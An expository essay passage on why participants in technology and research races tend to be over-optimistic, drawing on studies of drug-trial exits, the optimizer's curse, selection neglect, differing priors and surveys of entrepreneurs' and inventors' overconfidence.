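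Some firms leave for reasons other than doubt about feasibility. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a race in which a firm that solves the first stage can announce the solution or keep it secret. Late in the race, it keeps quiet in the hope that its rival will leave. The rival leaves earlier than it would if it were working alone, because it comes to worry more about having fallen behind than about the problem having no solution. It would be a mistake to treat this exit as evidence against the technology, since the remaining firm may already have solved the first stage. An exit by a rival that has run out of money is just as uninformative about feasibility.

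A better test is therefore to compare how racers respond to different exits. If they are learning about feasibility from exits, they should respond most when the rival was working on the same technology, and less once they have plenty of evidence of their own.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, found this pattern in drug development. He followed 10,639 projects, each testing one drug against one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. When a rival abandoned a drug for the same disease that used the same biological mechanism, a project's exit rate over the next two quarters was 109% higher than otherwise. If the rival's drug used the same mechanism against a different disease, the increase was 17%. If it was for the same disease but used a different mechanism, the exit rate did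 not change on average. Projects that had already reached phase III, the final stage of trials, did not respond to phase II failures.

Losing a competitor should make a market more attractive, so a doubling of the exit rate suggests that the bad news about the technology was strong. Krieger found no rise in exits during the three quarters before a rival's announcement. Exits might have risen then if similar drugs were just failing at around the same time.

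Most optimists still stayed. Firms dropped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even after the rate doubled, more than 97% would survive a given quarter. Reactions varied. When Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing the competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own. But when Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug solanezumab failed in 2016, some teams working on the same theory of the disease remained hopeful.

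Krieger's results show that firms learn from each other's failures, but they can't establish whether the firms had disagreed because of private evidence or differing priors. A failed trial is itself evidence, and companies usually announce that a project has ended and often give a reason. Even people with differing priors would become more doubtful on hearing that a similar drug didn't work. The two explanations predict different reactions when a rival leaves and its reasons stay secret. Racers should still react if they think the rival had private evidence, but not if they attribute the disagreement to differing priors.

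Another way to separate the explanations is to watch whether a disagreement shrinks as people come to share the same information. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, tried something similar with professional forecasters, comparing predictions of growth and inflation for the same year made at different times beforehand. The forecasters disagreed most when the year was furthest away, and their differences persisted over time. If private information were the main cause, they should have disagreed least at that point, because such information is of little use far in advance. Patton and Timmermann conclude that the forecasters had different priors or different models of the economy.

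*Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations* (Ahn and Farmer, 2024) gives a more mixed answer. In normal times, forecasters' long-term beliefs explain most of their disagreement about distant inflation, while private information explains their disagreement about the near future. During downturns, they also react differently to the same public news. If racers do too, a rival's published failure could discourage one of them but not another.

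The feasibility of an unbuilt technology looks more like a question about the distant future, which suggests that differing priors explain much of the disagreement and that many optimists will discount a rival's exit. But private signals probably account for more of the disagreement in a research race than in economic forecasting. Economic forecasters work largely from the same published statistics, while a laboratory can keep its experiments secret for years.

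## Can the remaining racers be too optimistic if nobody is biased?

The people still in a race are more optimistic than those who stayed out or left, but they may also be right. Ana may have been the only one of the five candidates who understood the project. Still, there is a statistical reason to doubt the estimates of people who enter. Even if nobody considering a project is vain or prone to wishful thinking, and their estimates are right on average, those who go ahead will tend to be the ones whose estimates were too high.

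### Why entrants overestimate

Suppose a project is worth zero after costs, and a thousand people estimate its value independently. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the average estimate is correct. Each person enters only if they expect to make more than the $10 million they could earn elsewhere.

About 159 people enter. Their average estimate is $15 million, or 1.5 standard deviations, and all of it is error. The 841 who stay out expect an average loss of $2.9 million, so they are slightly too pessimistic. If the bar were $20 million, only 23 people would enter, and they would overestimate by $24 million on average. Expensive races, which select most strongly for optimists, may therefore also attract the people with the largest errors.

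The same thing happens when one person chooses among several projects. If all of them are worth zero and the estimates are equally noisy, the highest of five estimates will be about $12 million too high on average. The highest of ten will be about $15 million too high, and the highest of a hundred about $25 million. This is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The average overestimate is smaller when the projects differ in value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. For example, if one project is worth $100 million more than the rest, you will choose it whether or not you have overestimated it.

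These figures also apply to a hundred people judging one worthless project. The most optimistic of them overestimates its value by $25 million on average, and that person is likely to be the last one left in a long race.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner tends to pay too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this with the danger that one of several well-meaning people will act alone and cause harm. It points out that with more bidders, somebody is more likely to have overestimated the value.

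Unlike an auction, a research race lets in everyone whose estimate is above the bar. With a bar of $10 million, the average entrant overestimates by $15 million whether a hundred people or a million considered the project. More candidates do make the most optimistic entrant's estimate more extreme. They also increase the total loss, because every entrant pays for its own research, while in an ordinary auction only the winner pays.

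### How a careful racer corrects for this

A careful bidder avoids the winner's curse by bidding less than her estimate. A racer can make a similar correction with Bayes' rule. Let x be her raw estimate and m the average value of projects of this kind. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, with standard deviations τ and σ, she should expect

m + k(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

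The fraction k is how much of the gap between her estimate and the average project's value she should believe. If the true values vary as much as the errors, k is one half. When the average project is worth zero, someone whose raw estimate is $30 million should then expect $15 million. If all projects of this kind are worthless, k is zero. Anyone in the first example who knew that would have stayed out.

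When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers a person's expectations without changing which project looks best. Suppose she picks from ten projects, and both their true values and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of $10 million. Her highest raw estimate will average $22 million, but her corrected estimate will average $11 million, which is also the average true value of the project she picks.

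Racers who make this correction are right on average over all projects, but they are still too optimistic about the bad ones. With the same standard deviations, suppose people enter when their corrected estimate is above $5 million. If the project is worth nothing, the entrants expect $7.6 million on average. If it is worth $20 million, they expect $11.4 million on average, which is $8.6 million too little. A historian who studies a failed race will therefore find that the entrants were too hopeful, even if they made the best possible use of what they knew.

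A racer should also take into account the people who chose not to enter. If a hundred people looked at the project independently and she alone entered, the other ninety-nine probably had lower estimates, so she should reduce hers further. A firm with a good test result should do the same when it learns that its rival's test went badly. But a racer seldom knows how many people considered the project and decided against it.

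Noise alone therefore can't make careful racers too optimistic on average. Racers who are too optimistic on average must either have differing priors, and so see no reason to move toward other people's views, or commit selection neglect, which means failing to allow for how a sample or choice was selected.

People's opinions of their own ability may be an exception. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, shows that people who learn by Bayes' rule can end up overconfident on average if working harder makes their results variable enough. If working harder leaves the variability unchanged or reduces it, they end up underconfident.

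### Optimism from differing priors

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed how differing priors produce over-optimism. People try to choose the action most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to choose one whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated.

Suppose three founders want to build the same machine and know of three routes to it. Each has a different favourite, which they think has a 60% chance of being sound, and they give the other two routes a 30% chance each. Each founder chooses their favourite, so each puts the chance that their own route is sound at 60%, while the average of the three founders' estimates for that route is 40%.

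Each founder also thinks that the other two have chosen badly and will do worse. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, explains that this follows from choosing, because if you thought someone else's choice was better than yours, you would have made it yourself.

The founders are too optimistic if their average opinion is right, but it may be wrong. If such routes are sound 40% of the time, each founder overestimates by 20 percentage points. If they are sound 60% of the time, the founders are right about their own routes and too pessimistic about everyone else's. Differing priors can therefore explain why racers look too optimistic to outsiders, but only evidence about the technology can show whether the outsiders are right.

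Differing priors also affect how people explain failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time on a sound route and 10% of the time on an unsound one. A founder thinks her favourite route has a 60% chance of being sound, and an outsider thinks it has a 40% chance. If she tries it and fails, Bayes' rule implies that she should now think there is a 45% chance that the route is sound and she was unlucky, while the outsider should put this at only 27%. If she succeeds, she should be 88% sure that the route is sound, and the outsider 77% sure. She gives her choice of route more credit for a success than the outsider does, and blames luck more for a failure, even though both have reasoned correctly from their priors.

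Van den Steen argued in an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), that such biases hinder learning. In the example, the outsider would switch routes after one failure, because the untried routes, at 40%, would then look better. The founder would need three failures before her favourite looked worse than the alternatives, and her colleagues might think she was making excuses.

People with differing priors can also become too sure of their estimates. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, points out that someone combining several pieces of information gives too much weight to those whose precision they overestimate and too little to those whose precision they underestimate. They therefore overestimate the precision of the final answer, and this error tends to grow as they get more data, so a racer who has spent years collecting evidence may be more overconfident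 than a newcomer.

### Forgetting that you chose the highest estimate

People can also be too optimistic because they don't correct for having picked the option that looked best. Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2017) tested this in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, using four studies with students and managers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants estimated house sale prices, job candidates' scores or the amount of money in jars. They were generally unbiased when they judged each option separately, but they significantly overestimated the one they thought was the most valuable in a set.

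In one of the studies, people saw the listing sheets of six recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had fetched the highest price, and estimated that price. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that they overestimated it significantly compared with people who estimated the price of a single house assigned at random. A random house is as likely to look too good as too bad, so the comparison separates the effect of choosing from any general tendency to guess too high.

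People may have overrated the house only after picking it, to justify their choice. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment and found that people had already overestimated the houses they later chose. Self-justification therefore isn't needed to explain the error, though it could still add to it in real life, where people spend years defending a choice.

The effect was larger when there were more options, when their true values were closer together and when people were less certain of those values. Early research on a new technology often involves many untested approaches with little evidence to separate them, so it should be especially prone to this error. Feiler's advice was still to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it."

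The house buyers could see all the options they were choosing among. A founder deciding whether to enter a race may have only one project in mind, and the comparison is with other people who considered it, whom she may never meet. People who forget to correct for having chosen among six houses in front of them are unlikely to correct for a comparison with strangers.

### Learning only from projects that went ahead

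A cautious newcomer might try to avoid these errors by looking at how similar projects turned out, but projects that nobody started leave no results. In Jehiel's model, investors look up past projects that give them the same impression as their own, work out the average return, and invest if it is higher than the cost. They can see every project that went ahead, including the failures.

Here is Jehiel's main example with numbers added. Half of all possible businesses are lucrative and bring in $10 million, and the other half bring in nothing. Opening one costs $6 million. An investor's impression of a lucrative business is equally likely to be good or medium, and their impression of a poor one is equally likely to be medium or bad. Different investors form their impressions independently because they look at different features. A medium impression is uninformative, so a business that gives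 one brings in $5 million on average, which is less than it costs to open. A rational investor therefore opens a business only after a good impression.

A newcomer then studies the businesses that rational investors have opened, all of which are lucrative. Half of them look medium to her, because she notices different features from the people who opened them. She concludes that medium-looking businesses always bring in $10 million, overlooking that somebody else saw good signs in every business she studied. She opens a medium-looking business and loses $1 million on average.

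If all investors follow the newcomer's rule, they open poor businesses too, which makes the record less misleading. Medium-looking businesses in the record now bring in $6.7 million on average, still more than the $6 million cost, so the investors keep making the same mistake. The bias is weaker when everyone is naive than when the naive learn from experts. Jehiel describes the extra bias in the second case as a harm that rational investors do to others.

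The effect depends on investors forming different impressions of the same project. If they all noticed the same features, a project that looked mediocre to the newcomer would also have looked mediocre to its original investor, who would not have opened it, and the record would not mislead anyone. The effect also depends on better impressions indicating better returns. Jehiel gives an example where they don't, and the same rule leads to too little investment.

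Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested the theory on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. Each project consisted of three ten-sided dice and succeeded if they added up to at least 22. Participants saw only one of the dice before deciding whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and success paid €3.40. If the visible die showed an 8, the project had a 28% chance of success and an average payoff of 95 cents. A 9 raised the chance to 36% and the average payoff to €1.22. A risk-neutral person should therefore invest only on a 9 or a 10, which come up 20% of the time.

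Participants knew these rules, so they could have worked out the odds and ignored what others had done. They also saw a growing record of projects that two other people had invested in after looking at different dice. Suppose your die shows a 6, which means the true chance of success is 15%. If the others invest only when they see a 6 or higher, 30% of the recorded projects where your die showed a 6 will have succeeded, which is just enough to make investing look worthwhile. Someone who trusts the record completely would end up investing half the time.

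Here is how often people invested in the last five rounds:

| What participants saw | Share of opportunities taken |
| --- | --- |
| All of the others' projects | 28% |
| Only projects the others invested in | 36% |
| The same, with a perfectly informed computer replacing one person | 42% |
| Only projects invested in, with everyone looking at the same die | 29% |

The differences are in the directions Jehiel predicted. Hiding the projects that nobody invested in made people invest more, and learning from an expert made them invest more still. When everyone looked at the same die, the effect almost disappeared. A general love of gambling would not explain this pattern, though something other than selection neglect must explain why people invested 28% of the time when they could see everything. Investment rose only to 36%, well short of the 50% that complete trust in the record would produce,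 so many participants must have made some correction or used the rules they had been given.

In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues measured how naive each of about 1,000 online participants was. Each person made a set of investment choices in the dice game and in each of two lotteries with stated odds. One lottery used the true odds, and the other used the odds that a naive reader would take from the record. In the main version, about 80% of people were at least partly naive, and 54% invested exactly as often in the dice game as in the lottery with the naive odds. Barron and colleagues classed only 3% as following the true odds exactly.

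People also invested too much in this game when they saw no record, so some of those classed as naive may just have found the odds hard to calculate. Barron and colleagues therefore ran a version in which a total of 17 was enough to succeed. People with no record then behaved more as they did with the true odds, but about 79% of those who saw the record were still at least partly naive. Using two dice instead of three reduced the error, but leading questions and extra information about the past projects did not.

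The builders of an unprecedented technology have no record of earlier attempts at the same project, so they presumably rely on looser comparisons, such as other ambitious ventures that somebody chose to fund. Those ventures had usually impressed at least one investor for reasons the newcomer may not know about, and the comparison could therefore mislead in the same way.

### Do failures show that entrants were overconfident?

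Hogarth and Karelaia (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, argue that fallible judgment is enough to explain why many new businesses fail, though people often blame the founders' overconfidence. Some people who lack the necessary skill will think they have it, start a business, and fail. Others who have the skill will wrongly think they lack it and never start a business, so nobody sees their mistakes.

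In a working-paper version, Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 potential entrepreneurs for each set of assumptions. People's estimates of their own skill were right on average but correlated only 0.5 with their true skill. In a tough market, where only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 38% of entrants failed and 93% had overestimated their skill. Even when the whole population underestimated its skill by 0.9 standard deviations, 22% of entrants failed. In an easy market, where 69% of people could succeed, the successful entrants had slightly underestimated their skill.

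These results mean that surveys of entrepreneurs in tough markets could find plenty of overestimation even in a population with no bias. They also undermine the popular argument that entrepreneurs who failed did so because they were more confident. In the simulations, failed entrants had overestimated themselves by more than successful ones because it takes a large overestimate to bring an unskilled person into the market.

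In the tough market, only 1.4% of people entered, though 16% had enough skill to succeed, so the failures that Hogarth and Karelaia call "excess entry" don't mean that too many people entered. Making everyone more confident would bring in more of the skilled people but also raise the failure rate. More accurate estimates would bring in skilled people while lowering the failure rate. When the correlation between people's estimates and their actual skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of entrants who fail drops from 38% to 8%, and the share of non-entrants who would have succeeded drops from 15% to 10%.

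However, this argument doesn't show that the entrants are too optimistic about their chances. The simulated entrepreneurs know how noisy their estimates are and enter only when their expected profit is positive. Someone at the entry threshold in the tough market has a raw estimate of her skill 2.2 standard deviations above average, but after correcting for noise she expects it to be only 1.1 above. Hogarth and Karelaia count her as overestimating because they compare her raw estimate with her true skill, but she could still give a realistic answer if asked for her chance of success. Fallible judgment therefore explains why reasonable people start businesses that fail, but if founders state inflated chances of success, they must also neglect selection, have unusual priors or be biased in some other way.

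Hogarth and Karelaia allow that psychology may also matter. They argue that the economic theory of risk-taking explains little about how people judge the risks they face, and they cite evidence that people deciding whether to enter a market think too much about themselves and too little about their competitors. *Entrepreneurial failure* (Artinger and Powell, 2016) likewise treats random error and psychology as separate kinds of explanation for the high failure rate. To measure a psychological bias, researchers would need to study everyone who considered entering, or give people a task in which the right level of confidence is known.

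In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs a description of a possible business, such as a laundry additive, followed by four pieces of information written to favour neither accepting nor rejecting it. After each piece, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive it made the venture and how likely they were to commit. They tended to interpret the neutral information as supporting whichever decision they were already leaning toward. That made them more confident, which led them to distort the next piece too.

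This happened whether they were leaning toward accepting the venture or rejecting it, so the bias pushes both believers and doubters toward certainty rather than making people optimistic in general. But the doubters then stay out, and anyone who studies only the people in the race will find those who have become too sure of success.

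## How overconfident are real entrepreneurs and inventors?

In the spring of 1985, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About two-thirds had started their firms and most of the rest had bought them. The typical owner had been in business for a year and was working at least 60 hours a week. The survey asked for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds of "any business like yours":

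| Odds given | Own business | Any business like it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 8.1 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |
| 5 out of 10 or better | 95% | 78% |
| 7 out of 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last five years under the same owner. If 5 out of 10 is realistic, the owners overestimated their chances by about three points. Roughly one of those points came from being too optimistic about their kind of business, and the other two from expecting to do better than other people in it.

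The benchmark is rough. The survey left "success" undefined, and the older studies often counted an owner who sold a thriving shop as a failure. Some of the weakest new businesses had probably closed before the survey, which gave the remaining owners some reason for hope. But Cooper and colleagues also checked whether the odds owners gave themselves tracked things that tend to predict success, such as education, relevant experience, partners and starting capital. Together these explained 1% of the variation. Well-prepared owners were not noticeably more hopeful than badly prepared ones, as they should have been if they were drawing on real knowledge of their own advantages.

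Selection can fill a market with people who will fail even if their estimates were unbiased before selection. But careful entrants who allowed for this effect would not give average odds of 8 in 10 to businesses that succeed half the time. Something else must have raised the owners' estimates, possibly after they entered. People tend to see an option as more attractive once they have chosen it, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering, and Cooper and colleagues think this is a large part of the explanation. Someone who gave sensible odds before signing the lease might give 10 out of 10 a year later. To find out whether overconfidence brings people into a market, researchers have to measure it when people decide to enter or earlier.

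### Betting on your own skill

In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied overconfidence with a laboratory game. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes and repeats it. In each round, every player has $10 and decides whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight winners. If there is room for four, the top four entrants gain $20, $15, $10 and $5, and the other entrants lose their $10. Players who stay out keep their money. The four winners gain $50 in total, so if nine players enter, the five losers lose as much as the winners gain. If a tenth player enters, the group loses money overall.

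Chance decides the players' ranks in twelve rounds, and skill at puzzles or a trivia quiz decides them in another twelve. The players learn their ranks only at the end. Because the same people play both versions, a taste for gambling would raise entry in both and cannot explain a difference between them. The players also forecast how many people will enter each round, and earn $1 for each correct forecast. The forecasts show whether people who enter a crowded market underestimated how many others would enter.

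In an experiment, Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered a market, and profits were lower, when the ranking of entrants depended on skill rather than chance. The entrants had mostly expected many others to enter. They thought the others would lose money on average but that they themselves would make money.

The effect was largest in groups who knew from their invitation that skill would affect their pay. This invitation attracted people who thought they were good at trivia, and they apparently forgot that everyone else in the room had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. It is a kind of selection neglect, and it would be a serious problem in a research race. A physicist who knows she is better than most physicists may forget that she will be competing only with physicists who think the same of themselves.

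However, six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions were all male. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, and found only very weak evidence that people entered more often when skill decided the ranking. People who had volunteered knowing that skill mattered entered less often than the others, because the women among them did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events and sensibly stayed out more. In a second experiment, the task was adding numbers, which favours neither sex. Entry was about the same whether skill or chance decided the ranking, and these volunteers behaved like the others.

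The original result may hold only for men, or only for tasks the players think they are good at. It may also have been partly luck, since there were only eight sessions. Either way, reference group neglect now seems to occur in some groups rather than being a general habit of people who enter competitions.

### Do hard goals attract too many people or too few?

Whether people overrate themselves relative to others also depends on how hard the task is. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let them choose which to compete on. Each group of 40 had one prize for each quiz, $45 for one and $90 for the other. A lottery decided who won each prize, and people who ranked higher among those competing for it got more tickets. A low score on the hard quiz was therefore no handicap if all the other competitors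 scored low too.

About two-thirds of people chose the easy quiz, and the size of the prize made almost no difference. People who chose the easy quiz could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard one. In a second experiment, people could also decline both contests and take a 10% chance of $15. Given that option, 64% competed on the easy quiz, 21% on the hard one and 15% on neither. Most of those who competed on the easy quiz would have done better, on average, on the hard one.

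The reason seems to be that people rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones, a pattern Moore and Healy described. Participants underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz, but they chose it because they thought they had beaten other people at it. They knew it would be the more crowded contest, and asking them to estimate everyone else's scores before choosing did not change their choices.

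Cain and colleagues found a similar pattern in real industries. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in each of 118 industries, and compared the answers with records of new firms. Industries that people thought they understood had higher rates of entry, even after allowing for how hard people thought it was to get started. For example, each year there were 911 new firms per 10,000 existing ones in groceries and related products, but only 130 in livestock farming. Cain and colleagues acknowledge that people may also come to think an industry is easy because they see many others entering it.

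Taken at face value, these results imply that a very hard technical goal will attract too few people, because most of those who could try will assume that others are better at it. I expect that to be true of the population at large. In the second experiment, though, the 33 people who entered the competition on the hard quiz thought, on average, that they had scored 5.3 out of 10 and that the average person had scored 5.1. They had actually scored 2.3, and the average was 1.9. They were right that they were better than average, and even slightly underestimated their lead, but they thought they had answered more than twice as many questions correctly as they had.

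This mistake cost them nothing in the quiz, because somebody was bound to win the prize. In a race toward a goal that may be out of reach, perhaps nobody will. A racer's absolute ability then matters a great deal and their rank much less. In the basic race, the break-even belief c/(λb) depends on the racer's own success rate and not on the rivals'. A team that thinks its rivals are better, but overrates its own speed, will therefore enter when it should stay out. (A large one-off entry cost would bring rank back in, since the team could recover the cost only by winning.)

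Suppose the five candidates all thought their success rate was 0.4 a year when it was really 0.2. Their break-even belief would fall from 10% to 5%, and Emil, who puts feasibility at 8%, would join. But people who expect to succeed quickly also treat each year of failure as stronger evidence that the goal is infeasible. Racing alone, Ana would give up after 8.4 years instead of 13. Overrating your own speed can therefore bring you into a race but make you leave sooner, whereas optimism about feasibility also keeps you in. This assumes that failure makes racers doubt the goal. If they doubt their own speed instead, they may stay longer.

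### Optimists who leave their jobs

Bolstering cannot explain optimism that people had before they started a business. *Curb your enthusiasm: optimistic entrepreneurs earn less* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) measured optimism while its subjects were still employees. According to the University of Bath's *It pays to be pessimistic shows new research into entrepreneurs*, the study used 18 years of data from the British Household Panel Survey and counted people as optimistic if their forecasts of their own finances tended to be too high.

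Among people who later worked for themselves, those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism, after allowing for what they had earned as employees. Among people who stayed in paid jobs, the optimists earned more than the less optimistic, so optimists are not simply worse workers. Dawson and colleagues conclude that mistaken expectations lead people to start businesses they shouldn't.

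For example, two employees might each earn £30,000 and be willing to leave for any business they expect to pay more. One forecasts accurately, so leaves only for a business that will pay more than £30,000. The other overestimates business incomes by a quarter, so will leave for one that pays just over £24,000. On average, the optimist ends up with a worse business, even if the two are equally good at running one.

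This is better evidence of mistaken entry than a high failure rate is, though optimists may be accepting lower pay for work they enjoy. Few self-employed people are trying to invent anything, so their average earnings are weak evidence about who wins a race with one enormous prize. Optimists could do worse on average in such races and still be most of the winners.

Entrepreneurs seem to be more optimistic than most people. Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* cites a survey of 6,000 American entrepreneurs, who were more likely to be optimistic than people with similar finances, education and backgrounds. But the difference may have more to do with being in charge than with owning a business. *Are Entrepreneurs more Optimistic and Overconfident than Managers and Employees?* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2015) reports tests of 2,058 people. Entrepreneurs had the most optimistic general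 outlook, though the average entrepreneur was no more optimistic than a successful manager. On tests of overconfidence with money at stake, entrepreneurs were no more overconfident than managers, and both groups were more overconfident than employees.

*Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers* (Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof, 2025), a later comparison of 2,404 people, found no difference between entrepreneurs and managers even in general optimism. Neither comparison can establish whether optimists rise to these positions or whether the positions make people optimistic. If optimists do rise, a salaried executive who leads a large company into a technology race may be as optimistic as a founder running a startup. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2012) cite field studies that found a positive link between managers' overconfidence and innovation.

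### After an expert says stop

Independent inventors are closer to the racers in the models, because they often work on things that nobody has made before. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed inventors whose projects had been assessed as poor and who had been advised to stop. The assessments predicted failure well, but 29% of the inventors kept spending money on their projects and 51% kept spending time.

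The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the general population, but only optimism helped to predict who would carry on. After being advised to quit, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Overconfidence, which here meant trusting one's own judgment too much, made no difference. Adomdza's thesis *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* had reported much the same for inventors who consulted a Canadian agency. Overconfidence did not matter, but optimism did, and so did the illusion of control, which is the belief that you can influence things beyond your control.

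That resembles the calculation for Ana, in which optimism about the project keeps a racer going but a high opinion of her own speed does not. The resemblance is loose, though, because the inventors were overconfident about their judgment in general, not about how fast they could work.

The headline figures count the inventors who continued, but do not by themselves show how many stopped because of the advice. Most of the inventors did stop spending money. Many of those who continued may have been tinkering in the evenings, which costs little and could be worth doing for fun even if the chance of success is tiny.

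### Sunk costs

Past spending also predicted who would carry on. Åstebro and colleagues found, for example, that inventors who had already spent $10,000 spent another $10,000 after being advised to quit. This suggests an explanation other than optimism, because people often feel that stopping would waste what they have put in. Money or time that you have spent and cannot get back is a sunk cost. It should not affect whether you continue, and the break-even belief in the basic race does not depend on it.

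Someone who stays with a project because of what he has already spent on it can look just like an optimist, even if he privately thinks the project is no longer worth its cost.

Yet the inventors' figures do not prove that sunk costs kept them going. Those who had spent the most presumably had the most faith in their inventions, and a questionnaire about general optimism would capture only part of that faith. Past spending can also reduce the amount still needed. Suppose an invention costs $20,000 to develop and has a 50% chance of bringing in $30,000. It isn't worth starting, because the expected income is only $15,000. But once you have spent $10,000, it is worth spending the other $10,000 to finish it. Johannes Müller-Trede of IESE Business School argues that even honouring sunk costs themselves isn't always irrational.

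Sunk costs may also create optimism. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) found that people who had already put money into a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who had not. A racer who has spent ten years and a fortune may therefore be hopeful because she stayed, though an observer would assume the reverse. It is unclear how often this happens outside questionnaires. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from people's actual behaviour as limited and inconsistent.

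In principle, researchers could distinguish optimism from attachment to past spending by following racers over time. Each year of failure makes an optimist more willing to quit, while growing sunk costs should make a person less willing. Researchers would have to ask the same racers to estimate their odds every year, and see whether they stay after those odds are too low to justify the cost. Counting how many leave each year isn't enough, because the exit rate can also fall once the doubters have gone.

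### Founders who take the hint

Some founders do respond to bad news. Howell (2021), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied competitions in which new ventures present their plans to a panel of judges. A working version of the paper covers 87 competitions with 4,328 ventures. Founders privately learned their rank in 34 of the competitions and learned only whether they had won in the other 53.

Low-ranked ventures are weaker on average, so more of them would close even if founders never learned their rank. Howell therefore compared the gap between low-ranked and high-ranked losers in competitions with and without feedback. Without feedback, losers in the bottom half were about 6 percentage points less likely to continue than losers in the top half. With feedback, the gap was 8.6 points wider. On average, 66% of ventures closed and 34% survived, so 8.6 points amounts to a 13% increase in closures,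 or the loss of about one in four survivors.

The founders were right to pay attention to the feedback. Even among losers, ranking higher by a tenth of the field was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of raising outside money later, compared with an average chance of 24%. Most of those who quit because of the feedback did so within six months. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that founders are so overconfident that they ignore what other people think.

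But some founders responded much less than others. Women were more than twice as responsive as men, who led at least 72% of the ventures. Founders responded less when there were few judges or the judges disagreed. They also responded less if they had already incorporated or raised money, or if they were building hardware instead of software. In an earlier version of the paper, Howell (2017) found that founders responded to low marks for their team, finances, business model or market, but not to low marks for their technology.

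There are sensible reasons for this. Founders probably know more about their technology than the judges do, though they may know less about the market. When a project is very uncertain and hard to restart, it can also be worth learning more before abandoning it. But an overconfident founder would give the same reasons for ignoring bad news. A race to build an unproven machine has most of the features that made founders less responsive in Howell's data, including hardware, large commitments and experts who disagree.

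### Why experience doesn't cure it

In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed nearly 1,000 small firms in Utah for over a year and found that many owners kept overestimating their prospects, even though running a business gives them feedback every month. On average, owners overestimated their next month's revenue growth by 5%, which would compound to about 80% over a year. Among firms at least seven years old, the typical overestimate was still 4%.

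One reason is that the owners forgot their mistakes. When asked how far off their past forecasts had been, the typical owner recalled an error of zero. Yang and colleagues showed some of them their real errors every month, but this didn't help, apparently because the owners began to blame outside events. Another group of owners wrote down theories about their business and then tested them. Those who put more effort into testing became less prone to overestimate, while those who put more effort into theorising became more prone to it. A laboratory with an elaborate theory of why its approach will work, and few ways to test it, might also become more prone to overestimate.

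Competition may not remove these owners either. Yang and colleagues argue that overconfident people work very long hours, which raises their profits on paper and helps their businesses survive. The typical owner thought an extra hour of work brought in $3. After correcting the forecasts and counting the value of the owner's time, they estimated a loss of $70. An owner can therefore outlast more realistic rivals by working hours that would be worth more elsewhere. These results are preliminary, and people in Utah are unusually optimistic, but the same thing could happen wherever founders can keep a project going by overworking.

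### From shops and gadgets to laboratories

The owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey are the least like people in a technology race, because nobody doubts that a shop can exist. They were optimistic about their own abilities and their local market. In a race toward an unproven technology, the main question is whether it can be built at all, and none of these studies measured optimism about that separately. The inventors are more like people in such a race, but an inventor who ignores a poor assessment may be too hopeful about the device or about the demand for it, and the survey figures do not separate the two.

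Researchers can also show overconfidence more easily in a shopkeeper than in a laboratory developing an unprecedented technology. Thousands of similar shops have opened before, so researchers can compare the odds the owner gives with how those shops fared. The laboratory's project has no such record. The inventors' advisers had seen enough inventions to give reliable advice, but a laboratory attempting something new may be better informed than anyone who could advise it to stop.

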